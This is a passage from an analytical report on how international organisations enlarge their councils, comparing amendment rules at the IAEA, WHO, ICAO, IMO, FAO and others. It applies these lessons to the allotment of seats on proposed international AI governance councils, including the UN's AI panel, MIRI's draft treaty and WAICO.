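WHO's rule is almost the same as the IAEA's. Under Article 73 of its constitution, amendments "come into force for all Members" once two-thirds of the Health Assembly have voted for them and two-thirds of the members have accepted them. The United Nations' *Amendments to articles 24 and 25 of the Constitution* records that the amendment of 16 May 1998, which raised the Executive Board from 32 seats to 34, took effect on 15 September 2005. Europe and the Western Pacific each gained one seat. According to WHO, the Cook Islands had asked for a Board of 34 on behalf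 of the Western Pacific in September 1995, ten years before the amendment took effect.

This amendment appears to have been uncontroversial. WHO reported that by 17 March 1999, ten months after its adoption, 39 of the required 128 states had accepted it. The other 89 acceptances took six and a half years. The previous enlargement, which added one seat for the Western Pacific, had taken even longer, from May 1986 to July 1994, according to *Amendments to Articles 24 and 25 of the Constitution*, published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs.

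Slow acceptance can also cause amendments to overlap. An organisation that needs seven or eight years for each change may want another before the last one has taken effect. WHO warned in 1999 that two sets of amendments to the same two articles could exist side by side unless the Health Assembly took care when adopting the second.

WHO's record shows that an amendment can take effect even when individual states have little to gain from it, although a small stake may slow it down. Two extra seats in an organisation of 191 members gave each state very little, and states outside the two regions gained nothing. Enough states still accepted the amendment, so small stakes alone may not explain the IAEA's delay.

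### ICAO's enlargement of 2016

ICAO is a closer comparison because the dates of all its ratifications are available. In October 2016 its Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 36 members to 40. According to the text in the UK government's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to Article 50(a)* (2022), it did so because "a large number of Contracting States" wanted better-balanced representation.

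Under Article 94(a) of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, the Assembly sets the number of ratifications an amendment needs, which "shall not be less than two-thirds of the total number of contracting States". The Assembly chose 128, two-thirds of the membership in 2016, and the requirement stayed at 128 when more states joined. According to ICAO, Ecuador deposited the 128th ratification on 12 June 2026, and the enlargement took effect the same day, after nine years and eight months.

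Fixing the number of ratifications required made almost no difference in this case. ICAO gained only two members in those years, so a requirement that rose with membership would have reached 129. Iran supplied the 129th ratification a week after Ecuador ratified. A fixed number would have helped the IAEA much more, though not enough to bring its amendment into force.

The ICAO and IAEA amendments gained support at a similar pace in their first five years. ICAO's had 68 ratifications by the end of 2021, or 53 per cent of the number it needed, according to a count from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol relating to an amendment to Article 50(a)*. At the same stage, the end of 2004, the IAEA's had 45 per cent of the acceptances it needed. ICAO's then gained another 60 ratifications in four and a half years, while the IAEA's gained only nine acceptances in the next five.

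ICAO's meetings seem to have helped. Twelve ratifications arrived within a few days of the opening of its Assemblies in 2019, 2022 and 2025, when ministers were already travelling to Montreal and could deliver the documents in person. ICAO also gave governments a standard package explaining the amendment and the reasons to ratify it. The IAEA's secretariat has recently offered similar help, though much longer after its amendment was adopted. Ratifications of ICAO's amendment sped up sharply near the end, with five between 8 May and 12 June 2026. By then, a minister asked for the 125th of the 128 ratifications needed could see that it would help bring the amendment into force.

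Many governments that have not accepted the IAEA's amendment ratified ICAO's. Thirty-three African states had ratified ICAO's amendment by the time it took effect, while only ten have accepted the IAEA's. Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria, which were among those that first asked for more IAEA seats in 1977, ratified at ICAO, as did Jordan, Iraq and all six Gulf monarchies. These governments can evidently ratify a larger council when they want to. Aviation ministries may have pushed harder than nuclear agencies, many of which are small. The certainty of getting the seats may also have mattered, since ICAO's enlargement did not depend on a later agreement about Israel.

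The enlargement went ahead without ratification by Australia, China, Russia or the United States, which have not accepted the IAEA's amendment either. Formally, an ICAO amendment binds only "the States which have ratified it", but a council can hardly have 40 members for some states and 36 for others, and in practice the Assembly held one election for all of them. On 20 November 2026 it elected Ethiopia and Türkiye (133 votes each), Oman (125) and Indonesia (110) to the four new seats, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). The full list of members in Thome's *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (2026) still includes Australia, China and the United States.

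The ICAO enlargement agreed in 1990 took twelve years, but the one in 1961, under the same Article 94(a), took less than 13 months, from 21 June 1961 to 17 July 1962, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*.

### IMO's enlargement of 2021

IMO is attempting a larger change than ICAO and has made less progress. IMO's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* (2021), adopted on 8 December 2021, would raise the size of its Council from 40 members to 52. They take effect "12 months after its acceptance by two thirds of the Members" (IMO, 2022). IMO had 176 members in November 2025, according to its *Council, 135th session (C 135), 19 to 21 November, 2025* (2025), so it needs 118 acceptances. It had 35 in June 2026, whereas ICAO's amendment had 61 ratifications at the same point after adoption.

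Acceptances are also slowing. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* lists 16 in 2023, eight in 2024, four in 2025 and none in the first months of 2026. Only one came from Africa, and the records differ about which state it was. The Dutch database lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while the depositary's own list, the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, gives Congo.

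IMO's Assembly did set a target date. It asked members to accept the amendments in time for them to take effect by 2025, and told the Secretary-General to promote them. That required two-thirds of members to accept by the end of 2024, but by then 31 had done so. A target date worked at the UN in 1965 because five identifiable governments would have had to explain missing it, whereas at IMO no single government's delay is conspicuous.

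The content of the amendments may also discourage some states from accepting them. The amendments lengthen a Council term from about two years to four. Although the Council would grow from 40 seats to 52, states would compete for 52 places in any four years instead of 80, because each present seat comes up twice in that time. There is no direct evidence that this has discouraged any state, and IMO describes the text as adopted "with the general agreement of Members".

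IMO also still has time to enlarge its council. Its last enlargement was adopted on 4 November 1993 and took effect nine years later, on 7 November 2002, according to the United Nations' *Annex A. Ratifications, accessions, subsequent agreements, etc*. Those nine years included a final twelve-month wait. To match that pace, IMO would need 83 more acceptances by December 2029, well over twice as many as it has collected so far.

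### A vote of the full membership alone

On 16 November 1973 the Conference of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), in which every member has a vote, raised the FAO Council from 34 seats to 42. Article XX of FAO's constitution lets the Conference amend it by two-thirds of the votes cast, provided that this majority includes more than half of all members. An amendment that creates no new obligations for members "shall take effect forthwith", so governments did not have to ratify the enlargement.

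This distinction makes sense for council seats. A government can reasonably insist on its parliament's consent when a treaty imposes duties, but an extra seat for another country does not oblige it to do anything. The government loses influence, because its own vote, if it has one, counts for less. FAO lets a two-thirds majority impose that loss.

FAO's *Increase in the Number of Council Seats* (1973) gave two more seats each to Africa, Asia and the Far East, and Latin America, and one more each to Europe and the Near East. North America and the South-West Pacific gained none. The resolution, adopted only two years after the Conference had asked for a study of the question, both enlarged the Council and allocated the new seats, so no region had to rely on later negotiations for its share. It also recorded the view that the Council should never exceed a third of the membership.

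The FAO Conference added seven more seats to the Council in 1977, bringing the total to 49. The Council has stayed that size ever since, although the rule makes enlargement easy and FAO now has more than 190 members.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and telecommunication standards, can change the size of its Council without an amendment. Under Article 4 of its Convention, the Plenipotentiary Conference, a meeting of all members every four years, sets the number of seats, which "shall not exceed 25% of the total number of Member States". The Council has had 48 seats since 2010, the most this ceiling allows for 194 members. A 49th seat would require two more members, and few states are left to join, so the ceiling restricts enlargement to some extent, as a hard amendment rule does elsewhere.

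### Reviews and lists inside the treaty

The negotiators of two arms control treaties in the 1990s tried to provide for later changes to the councils they created. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has an Executive Council of 41 states. Article VIII of the Convention fixes each region's share and adds one seat that alternates between Asia and Latin America. Once all chemical weapons and the plants that made them have been destroyed, a majority of the Executive Council may ask the Conference of all parties to "review the composition" of the Council.

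The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, so the condition appears nearly met, though this is debatable because Japan has not finished destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War. More seriously, the clause lets the Conference review the Executive Council's composition but does not expressly allow the Conference to change it. If a change needs a formal amendment, a single vote against can defeat it. The Council still has its original 41 seats.

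The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, is a much closer parallel to the IAEA's problem. Its Executive Council would have 51 members from six regions, and Annex 1 lists the states in each. Governments adopted this list together with the seats, and the IAEA still has no such list. Annex 1 includes all twelve IAEA members that have no group. Of these, Israel and four Central Asian states are in the Middle East and South Asia region, and Laos and the Pacific islands are in a region that combines South East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East. Because those areas were merged, nobody had to decide which of them a new member should join.

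The list in Annex 1 "shall be updated, as appropriate, by the Conference" of the parties, without going through the treaty's amendment procedure. The Conference can add a state by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus, but any other change, such as moving a state to another region, needs consensus. Paragraph K does not distinguish between adding a state and making other changes.

Each region must also give one seat to whichever of its states has gone longest without serving, with alphabetical order breaking ties. A state on the list would eventually get a turn even if its neighbours never nominated it.

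Iran objected to Israel's place in this list during the negotiations in Geneva, but the final text kept Israel where it was. India, which had different objections, then blocked the treaty's adoption at the negotiating conference. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996. Iran signed two weeks later, with a declaration that Israel's inclusion in the region was politically motivated and departed from UN practice. In the declaration, Iran also predicted that confrontation within the region would make the Executive Council hard to form and that the Conference would eventually have to deal with the problem.

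Iran could therefore record its objection but could not block the list without voting down the test ban. Canada's abandoned 1997 package would have had the same effect at the IAEA.

The dispute continued anyway. The regional group has struggled to function in the commission preparing for the treaty's entry into force, and Israel has named its unequal standing in the region as one reason for not ratifying. Iran has not ratified either. The treaty is still not in force, mainly because 44 named states, including the United States and China, must ratify it first. The Executive Council has never met, so nobody knows whether the guaranteed turn would have worked for Israel or how easily the Conference would update the list.

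### The case for making amendment hard

A government might respond that the procedure is meant to be difficult. When it joins an organisation, it accepts the council's authority on the understanding that the council will not be restructured against its wishes. If a single vote of the membership were enough, two-thirds of the members could redistribute the seats, and the rest would have to accept the result or leave.

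The outvoted minority may include the states whose support an organisation needs most. A Security Council resolution has little effect if the countries with the armies and the money reject it. Under a rule like FAO's, the General Assembly would have enlarged the Council in 1963 with the support of only one of the five permanent members. Under the Charter, the others had time to come round, and the delay was only 20 months. Broad consent matters for similar reasons on the IAEA Board, which can report a state to the Security Council. FAO's Council supervises budgets and programmes, so a government can more easily tolerate being outvoted on who sits there.

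The argument is weaker for the general two-thirds requirement than for the special role of the permanent members. At the IAEA and IMO, a state that does not respond counts as refusing, so the rule protects far more states that have simply not acted than states that object. It also gives the most important states no special protection. ICAO enlarged its Council without ratification by China or the United States, and both still sit on it. Where a rule does single out powerful states, as at the ILO, they can use it to defend a privilege as easily as to prevent an injustice.

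### What the cases have in common

| Body | Route | Threshold after the vote | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Ratification | Two-thirds of members, including all five permanent members | 1963–1965 | 11 to 15 seats |
| WHO Executive Board | Acceptance | Two-thirds of members | 1998–2005 | 32 to 34 seats |
| ILO Governing Body | Ratification | Two-thirds of members, including five of the ten chief industrial states | Since 1986 | Not in force; would go from 56 to 112 seats |
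| ICAO Council | Ratification | 128 states, fixed in 2016 | 2016–2026 | 36 to 40 seats |
| IMO Council | Acceptance | Two-thirds of members, then 12 months | Since 2021 | 35 of 118 acceptances in June 2026; would go from 40 to 52 seats |
| FAO Council | Conference vote | None | 1973 | 34 to 42 seats at once |
| ITU Council | Conference decision | None, but a ceiling of 25 per cent of members | Every four years | 48 seats since 2010 |
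| OPCW Executive Council | Review by the Conference | Destruction of chemical weapons, then a request by a majority of the Council | Since 1997 | Still 41 seats |
| Test-ban treaty, Annex 1 | Update by the Conference | None; two-thirds vote to add a state, consensus for other changes | Since 1996 | Never used, as the treaty is not in force |

Enlargements seem to go most smoothly when the vote settles everything, including who gets the seats, and when no state whose consent is required loses anything. The UN's enlargement in 1963 and FAO's in 1973 fit this pattern, and the ILO's 1986 amendment is the clearest exception. Having fewer steps after the vote also helps.

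When an enlargement was adopted may matter as much as the rule for bringing it into force. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the UN, ICAO and ILO all completed enlargements within two and a half years each, but none of the enlargements by ratification adopted since 1986 has taken less than seven years. The time ICAO needed rose from 13 months to nearly ten years, although its clause did not change. ICAO had fewer than half as many members in 1961, and the newly independent states of that decade had an urgent reason to want council seats. Governments may also be slower now because they have many more treaties to consider.

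Organisations also choose their own rules. States may have made it easy for FAO and ITU to change the size of their councils because those councils have little power over them. The low stakes could also explain why states agreed on the changes easily. If so, the IAEA could adopt FAO's clause and still find it hard to change the size of its Board.

Only the ILO asked powerful states to ratify the end of their own permanent seats, and only the IAEA made the new seats depend on a second agreement. With one example of each, we cannot separate the effect of either feature from that of everything else about the organisation. ICAO and the IAEA are the best pair to compare, because they have nearly the same ratification threshold and their amendments gained ratifications at a similar pace at first. But they differ in subject, decade, how hard their secretariats pressed for ratification, and how many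 members joined during the process.

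## How seats on an AI council could be allotted and changed

The IAEA Board can find a state in breach of nuclear safeguards, but no international council can yet do the same for rules on artificial intelligence (AI). The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individual experts rather than as representatives of states. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel reports once a year on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and it cannot set rules.

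### Regional balance on the UN panel

Resolution 79/325 calls for "balanced geographic representation" but reserves no seats for any region. The Secretary-General recommends all 40 members, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

Earlier drafts gave governments and regions a larger role. In March 2025 the negotiators proposed 20 appointed experts and a separate advisory committee of 40 elected by the Assembly, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes the version they preferred in May, which had a single panel and a selection committee, half of whose members would be elected from states' nominees. That draft would also have filled the panel's five leading posts from the five regional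 groups, but the June draft dropped this provision, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The June text (United Nations, 2025) does not include the limit of two per nationality, so that limit was added later.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The selectors judged expertise first and then considered geography, gender, discipline and level of development, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The table sorts the members by nationality, as listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, and compares each group's total with the total it would have if seats were proportional to its number of states.

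| UN group | Panel members | Proportional share of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| WEOG, with the United States | 15 | 6.0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 11.2 |
| African | 8 | 11.2 |
| GRULAC | 4 | 6.8 |
| Eastern European | 3 | 4.8 |

The Western group has two and a half times its proportional share, which is unsurprising if members were chosen first for expertise. Counting by nationality also understates the imbalance. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that more than half of the members work in Europe or North America, including nine in the United States. Four of the eight African members are professors at universities in the United States, Canada, Switzerland and Luxembourg.

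On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine objected to the Russian member because of his links to a state-owned bank.

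The list won 98 per cent of the vote, excluding abstentions, so it would have passed the 90 per cent test in the IAEA's paragraph K. Having the Secretary-General draft the list helped, and nobody has that job under paragraph K. Experts are also easier to place than states, because they can be classed by nationality without a group's consent. The panel has one member from Israel and two from the United States, which belongs to no group.

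But 117 is only 61 per cent of the UN's 193 members. If the appointments had needed the consent of two-thirds of all members, as an amendment to the IAEA Statute does, they would have failed by 12 votes.

### What the proposals leave open

The most detailed recent proposal for an AI treaty has no regional seats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risk of AI causing human extinction. Under the treaty, governments would ban the largest training runs and put most AI chips under inspection. An Executive Council would set policy, approve inspections and decide whether a state had violated the treaty. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus,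 so each would have a veto.

Scher and colleagues compare this Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the resemblance is slight, because no state has a veto on the Board.

Later members would be chosen by negotiation. Adding one would require an amendment, and amendments take effect "upon consensus of the Executive Council". Other parties could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not vote on amendments. The first enlargement could happen within days if Washington and Beijing agreed. Later ones would be harder, because each new member would also have a veto.

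A party that disliked an amendment could not easily leave either, because it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. An IAEA member that loses a vote on an amendment can leave without giving up its reactors.

The main argument for such a small Council is speed. AI develops quickly, so Scher and colleagues want changes to the agreement to need as few consents as possible. They also separate technical limits from questions of membership. For example, the head of the treaty's technical staff could tighten a limit on training immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval.

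*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a council much more like the IAEA's. The council would have overseen the UN panel, but the Assembly chose to have only experts. Forty states would have served three-year terms, with three or four seats for each region and the rest open to all. Since the UN has five regional groups, 15 to 20 seats would have been regional and 20 to 25 open.

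Giving every group the same number of seats would favour the smaller groups. With four seats each, Eastern Europe would have one for every six states and Africa one for every thirteen or fourteen. The Assembly's votes on the open seats could correct this or make it worse.

Morse and colleagues also wanted a norm that the leading AI countries always have a seat, because the panel would lose credibility without them. A norm is weaker than a designated seat, as Germany's defeat in the June 2026 Security Council election suggests. Their plan for the council has no test of which countries lead and no rule for changing the number of seats. If an Assembly resolution had created the council, another could presumably have changed it.

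The agreement to establish a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) provides for a council of states. Twenty-nine countries signed it on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Eight more had joined by early August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The members include China, Russia and Brazil but not the United States, the United Kingdom or any EU country.

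WAICO's Council takes the decisions, and any state may join the organisation. SESEC's account gives no regional shares or amendment procedure. WAICO has 37 members, so the Council might include them all. But if it has to ration seats by region, it will soon face the IAEA's problem, because none of its members Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan belongs to a regional group at the IAEA.

### Who must agree to a change

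None of these proposals covers in detail the choices that have caused the IAEA so much trouble. The suggestions below are inferences from the IAEA's record and from enlargements of other bodies, and they assume a council with real power over states.

Drafters first have to decide whether to put the number of seats in the treaty or in an annex that the full membership can change by vote. With an annex, the membership could respond to growth at a single meeting, but delegations could reopen the bargain over seats at every session. A majority could also pack the council by adding friendly members just before a vote on a violation. A ceiling in the treaty, like the ITU's, would limit packing, as would a rule that new seats stay empty until the next regular election.

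A vote of the full membership can change the allotment of seats at once, as it did at FAO. Outvoted states then have no further chance to reject the change, and they would mind this much more in a council that orders inspections than in one that supervises a budget. Requiring individual states to accept the change gives each parliament a say, but a government that never completes the paperwork counts as opposed.

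Tacit acceptance is a compromise between the two. The membership votes, governments then have a fixed period to object, and the change takes effect unless enough of them do. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea of 1974, an IMO treaty, uses this method for most of its technical rules. Objections from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own half the world's merchant tonnage, can stop a change.

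This method would have suited the IAEA, because most of the states that have not accepted the amendment have probably never decided against it. But it could bind a government to a change its parliament never discussed, which some constitutions may not allow. FAO's answer is that an extra seat imposes no new duty. That is less convincing for a council that can shut down data centres, because who sits on it affects how heavily existing duties fall on states.

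If drafters choose acceptance by states, they should specify whether the threshold changes with the membership. ICAO fixed its threshold on the day it approved an amendment. Under the same rule, the IAEA's threshold would have stayed at 86, and the 1999 amendment would now be 16 acceptances short instead of 52. But 86 is less than half of today's 182 members, so most members could be bound by an amendment they had never accepted. Requiring each new state to accept pending amendments when it joins would avoid this objection. It might deter some states from joining, but probably not many.

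A deadline for accepting an amendment gives ministries a reason to act sooner. But opponents can delay until the deadline, and if the amendment lapses, its supporters have to start again. A ten-year limit would have ended the IAEA's amendment in 2009, when it had about half the acceptances it needed. ICAO's enlargement would have survived the same limit with less than four months to spare, and a five-year limit would have ended both. It may be better to require the full membership to meet at the deadline and choose whether to extend, revise or drop the amendment.

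With scheduled reviews, no single state has to reopen the subject. Resolution 79/325 provides for a review at a meeting planned for 2027, where the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms. A review achieves little if those attending cannot change anything, which is the weakness of the conferences in MIRI's draft. The OPCW has a similar problem, so drafters who borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) does, would do well not to copy its review clause.

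If a review had full power over seats, states would campaign for years before each review. A narrower power might work better, such as letting the conference add elected seats only to restore an agreed ratio of seats to members, much as Spain proposed for the IAEA Board in 1982. The number of seats would still need a ceiling, or the council would eventually grow too large to reach decisions.

### Placing every state in a region

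A treaty could list every founding member's region in an annex, as the test-ban treaty does, and assign a region to each later member on the day it joins. If the groups could not agree on a state's region within, say, six months, a default would apply. The simplest default is the group with which the state stands for election at the UN. That would put Israel and the United States in the Western group, and the Central Asian countries in the Asia-Pacific group.

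No member would then pay its dues for years with nobody to nominate it. But the founders would have to settle the most bitter disputes before the treaty opened for signature, and a government that lost might refuse to sign.

Benmoussa's warning that a group might break up if forced to accept a member is harder to answer. The default should therefore determine only where a state may stand for election, and the group should remain free to choose whom it invites to its meetings. Blix's distinction between an area and a group supports this limit. A state that stood without its group's backing might still never win, so it would probably also need a guaranteed turn, as in the test-ban treaty.

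Drafters could also separate enlargement from disputes over which region a state belongs to, since paragraph K made one depend on the other. New seats would then take effect as soon as enough states had consented. The objection in 1999 was that an excluded state would lose its best leverage. That is a fair objection where states can be left without a region, but no state would need the leverage if each had a default region from the first day.

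### Who is "most advanced in AI"?

A council that reserves seats for the leading AI states needs a way to identify them. The IAEA's experts drew up criteria for nuclear technology under seven headings, but the Board has never used them. The leading states in AI look easier to identify at first, because much depends on computing capacity, which can be measured.

Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, the speed of an H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Inspectors could add up a country's chips in these units if they knew where the chips were. Much of MIRI's draft concerns how to find them, since governments may hide some from one another. Awarding seats for declared and inspected capacity might help, because a state that wanted a seat would have a reason to reveal its chips. The treaty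 would still have to specify which country gets credit for a data centre that stands in one country and belongs to a company from another.

Frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, are harder to compare. Training effort can also be measured, in total floating-point operations (FLOP), but developers often do not publish the figure. Scher and colleagues give estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for the American gpt-oss-120B. They also cite research suggesting that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a developer could match a three-year-old model with about a twenty-seventh of the computation. A country could therefore fall in a ranking by training effort because its researchers had become more efficient.

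Testing what models can do avoids that problem, and under MIRI's draft, technical staff would run such tests on declared models. A country could still keep its best model undeclared, or train one specifically to do well on the tests.

Rankings may also change faster than a council designates its members. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They put the next country a couple of years behind those two. IAEA designations last a year, so on these figures the leaders could change places between designations, but neither would fall out of the top two. The estimate is already a year old, and a council would need a new one for each designation.

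Two reserved seats would thus be fairly easy to fill, but ten would be much harder. The countries from third place down are presumably closer together, so small differences would decide which one got the tenth seat. Averaging the figures over three years would make the list more stable, but it could also seat countries that had already fallen behind.

Ranking states by AI capability also fits badly with a treaty meant to restrain that capability. MIRI's draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a state could not move up the ranking through training without violating the treaty. The states that led at signing would have a good chance of keeping their lead.

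The first IAEA Boards had seats for uranium producers, and makers of AI chips could claim similar seats on an AI council. Taiwan makes most AI chips, but Scher and colleagues expect it to follow the treaty through a separate arrangement, without becoming a party. The council would then have no member from the place with perhaps the strongest claim to a producer's seat.

An AI council would also need someone to judge which states qualify for seats. At the IAEA the outgoing Board does this, which lets sitting members assess their own claims. The council's staff could apply a published formula instead, although the choice of weights would favour some states over others.

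The UN panel may be poorly suited to ranking countries, because its mandate excludes military AI and policy prescriptions. Its members include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, whose work would count towards a country's rank. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) also argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not yet explained how it secures its independence.

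It might work best to have experts publish the measurements and let all the members choose the states every few years. Members could still choose for political reasons, but anyone could see how far their choices departed from the measurements.

### A council of 35 seats and 120 members

Suppose an AI council has 35 seats, and the 120 members of its organisation want to add six more. Their treaty might contain any one of three amendment clauses. All three first require a vote of the full membership, in which an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of more than half of all members. Under the voting clause, that vote is enough. Under the objection clause, the amendment takes effect a year later unless a third of the members object. Under the acceptance clause, two-thirds of all members must then accept the amendment.

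| Clause | What 120 members need | What blocks it | What 150 members need | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 80 votes | 41 votes against | 100 votes | 51 votes against |
| Objection | 80 votes, then fewer than 40 objections | 41 votes against or 40 objections | 100 votes, then fewer than 50 objections | 51 votes against or 50 objections |
| Acceptance | 80 votes, then 80 acceptances | 41 votes against or 41 states that do not accept | 100 votes, then 100 acceptances | 51 votes against or 51 states that do not accept |

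These figures assume that every member votes. If only 90 of the 120 do, the amendment needs 61 votes, and 30 votes against are enough to defeat it.

A determined opposition would do about equally well under any of the three clauses, because the blocking minorities are almost the same. The clauses differ in how they treat states that do nothing. If 70 states want the new seats and take every step needed to get them, 10 oppose them, and 40 neither vote nor reply to letters, the amendment passes by 70 votes to 10. Under the voting clause, the seats exist at once. Under the objection clause, they exist a year later, because 10 objections are too few to block them. Under the acceptance clause, the amendment has only 70 of the 80 acceptances it needs and could wait for decades.

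If 30 more states joined within a year after the vote, they would be too late to affect the result under the voting clause. Under the objection clause, they would raise the number of objections needed to block the amendment from 40 to 50, so the 30 newcomers could not block it on their own.

Under the acceptance clause, the 30 newcomers raise the number of acceptances required from 80 to 100. If they behaved like the IAEA's newer members, of whom 3 in 54 have accepted the 1999 amendment, about two would accept, and the amendment would be 28 acceptances short, up from 10. If joining the organisation had meant accepting the amendment, all 30 would count and the amendment would have the 100 acceptances it needs.

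Membership growth would also reduce the amendment's effect. The council starts with seats for 29 per cent of members, and six more seats would raise that share to 34 per cent. If membership grew to 150, however, the enlarged council's 41 seats would cover only 27 per cent. The acceptance clause could delay the enlargement for years, by which time even the larger council could be less representative than the original was at the start.

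### Would the leading AI states join?

The voting clause is the easiest for most members to accept and probably the least attractive to the United States and China, which would together have two of 120 votes. In a poorly attended session, 61 states could change the council's composition over both countries' objections.

American policy gives little reason to expect agreement. When the Assembly appointed the UN panel, the American delegate said that her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian governments, the Inquirer reported. The panel is only advisory, and a government that votes against such a body seems very unlikely to join a council that could restrict its companies and whose membership other states could change by vote. Another administration might see it differently, especially after a serious accident.

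China has been friendlier to international bodies on AI, but it has not yet had to accept one that could overrule it. WAICO is based in Shanghai and has no American member, so China's part in founding it is weak evidence of how China would treat a majority vote on its own data centres.

Both countries belong to organisations that can enlarge a council without their consent, such as ICAO, but those councils have far less power over what a country regards as its security. The leading states would probably accept the voting clause for an advisory council but refuse it for one that can order inspections, unless the treaty protected them in some other way.

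The Security Council's enlargement in 1963 suggests one way to protect the leading powers when a council grows. The permanent members could accept four more elected seats because they kept their vetoes. Adding seats would be harder under MIRI's draft, since every member of its Executive Council has a veto and a third member would change the bargain between the first two. A treaty could instead give the United States and China permanent seats and a veto over a short list of decisions, and let the full membership vote on the number of other seats. Adding six seats to a 35-seat council would then reduce the two countries' combined share of the votes from 5.7 to 4.9 per cent, but they would keep their vetoes.

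Other states would have good reason to resist, because either country could use its veto to stop a finding against itself, which no member of the IAEA Board can do. A privilege written into a treaty is also hard to remove, as the ILO has found. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions on those that refuse. At the panel's appointment, the Group of 77 asked for the "fair inclusion of developing countries", and a choice between chips and sanctions would not clearly meet that request.

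The objection clause could include a milder form of protection, modelled on the ship-safety convention. An enlargement would fail if a third of the members objected, or if the objecting states together held half of the declared computing capacity. A country that held more than half by itself would in effect have a veto, but would lose it once others caught up.
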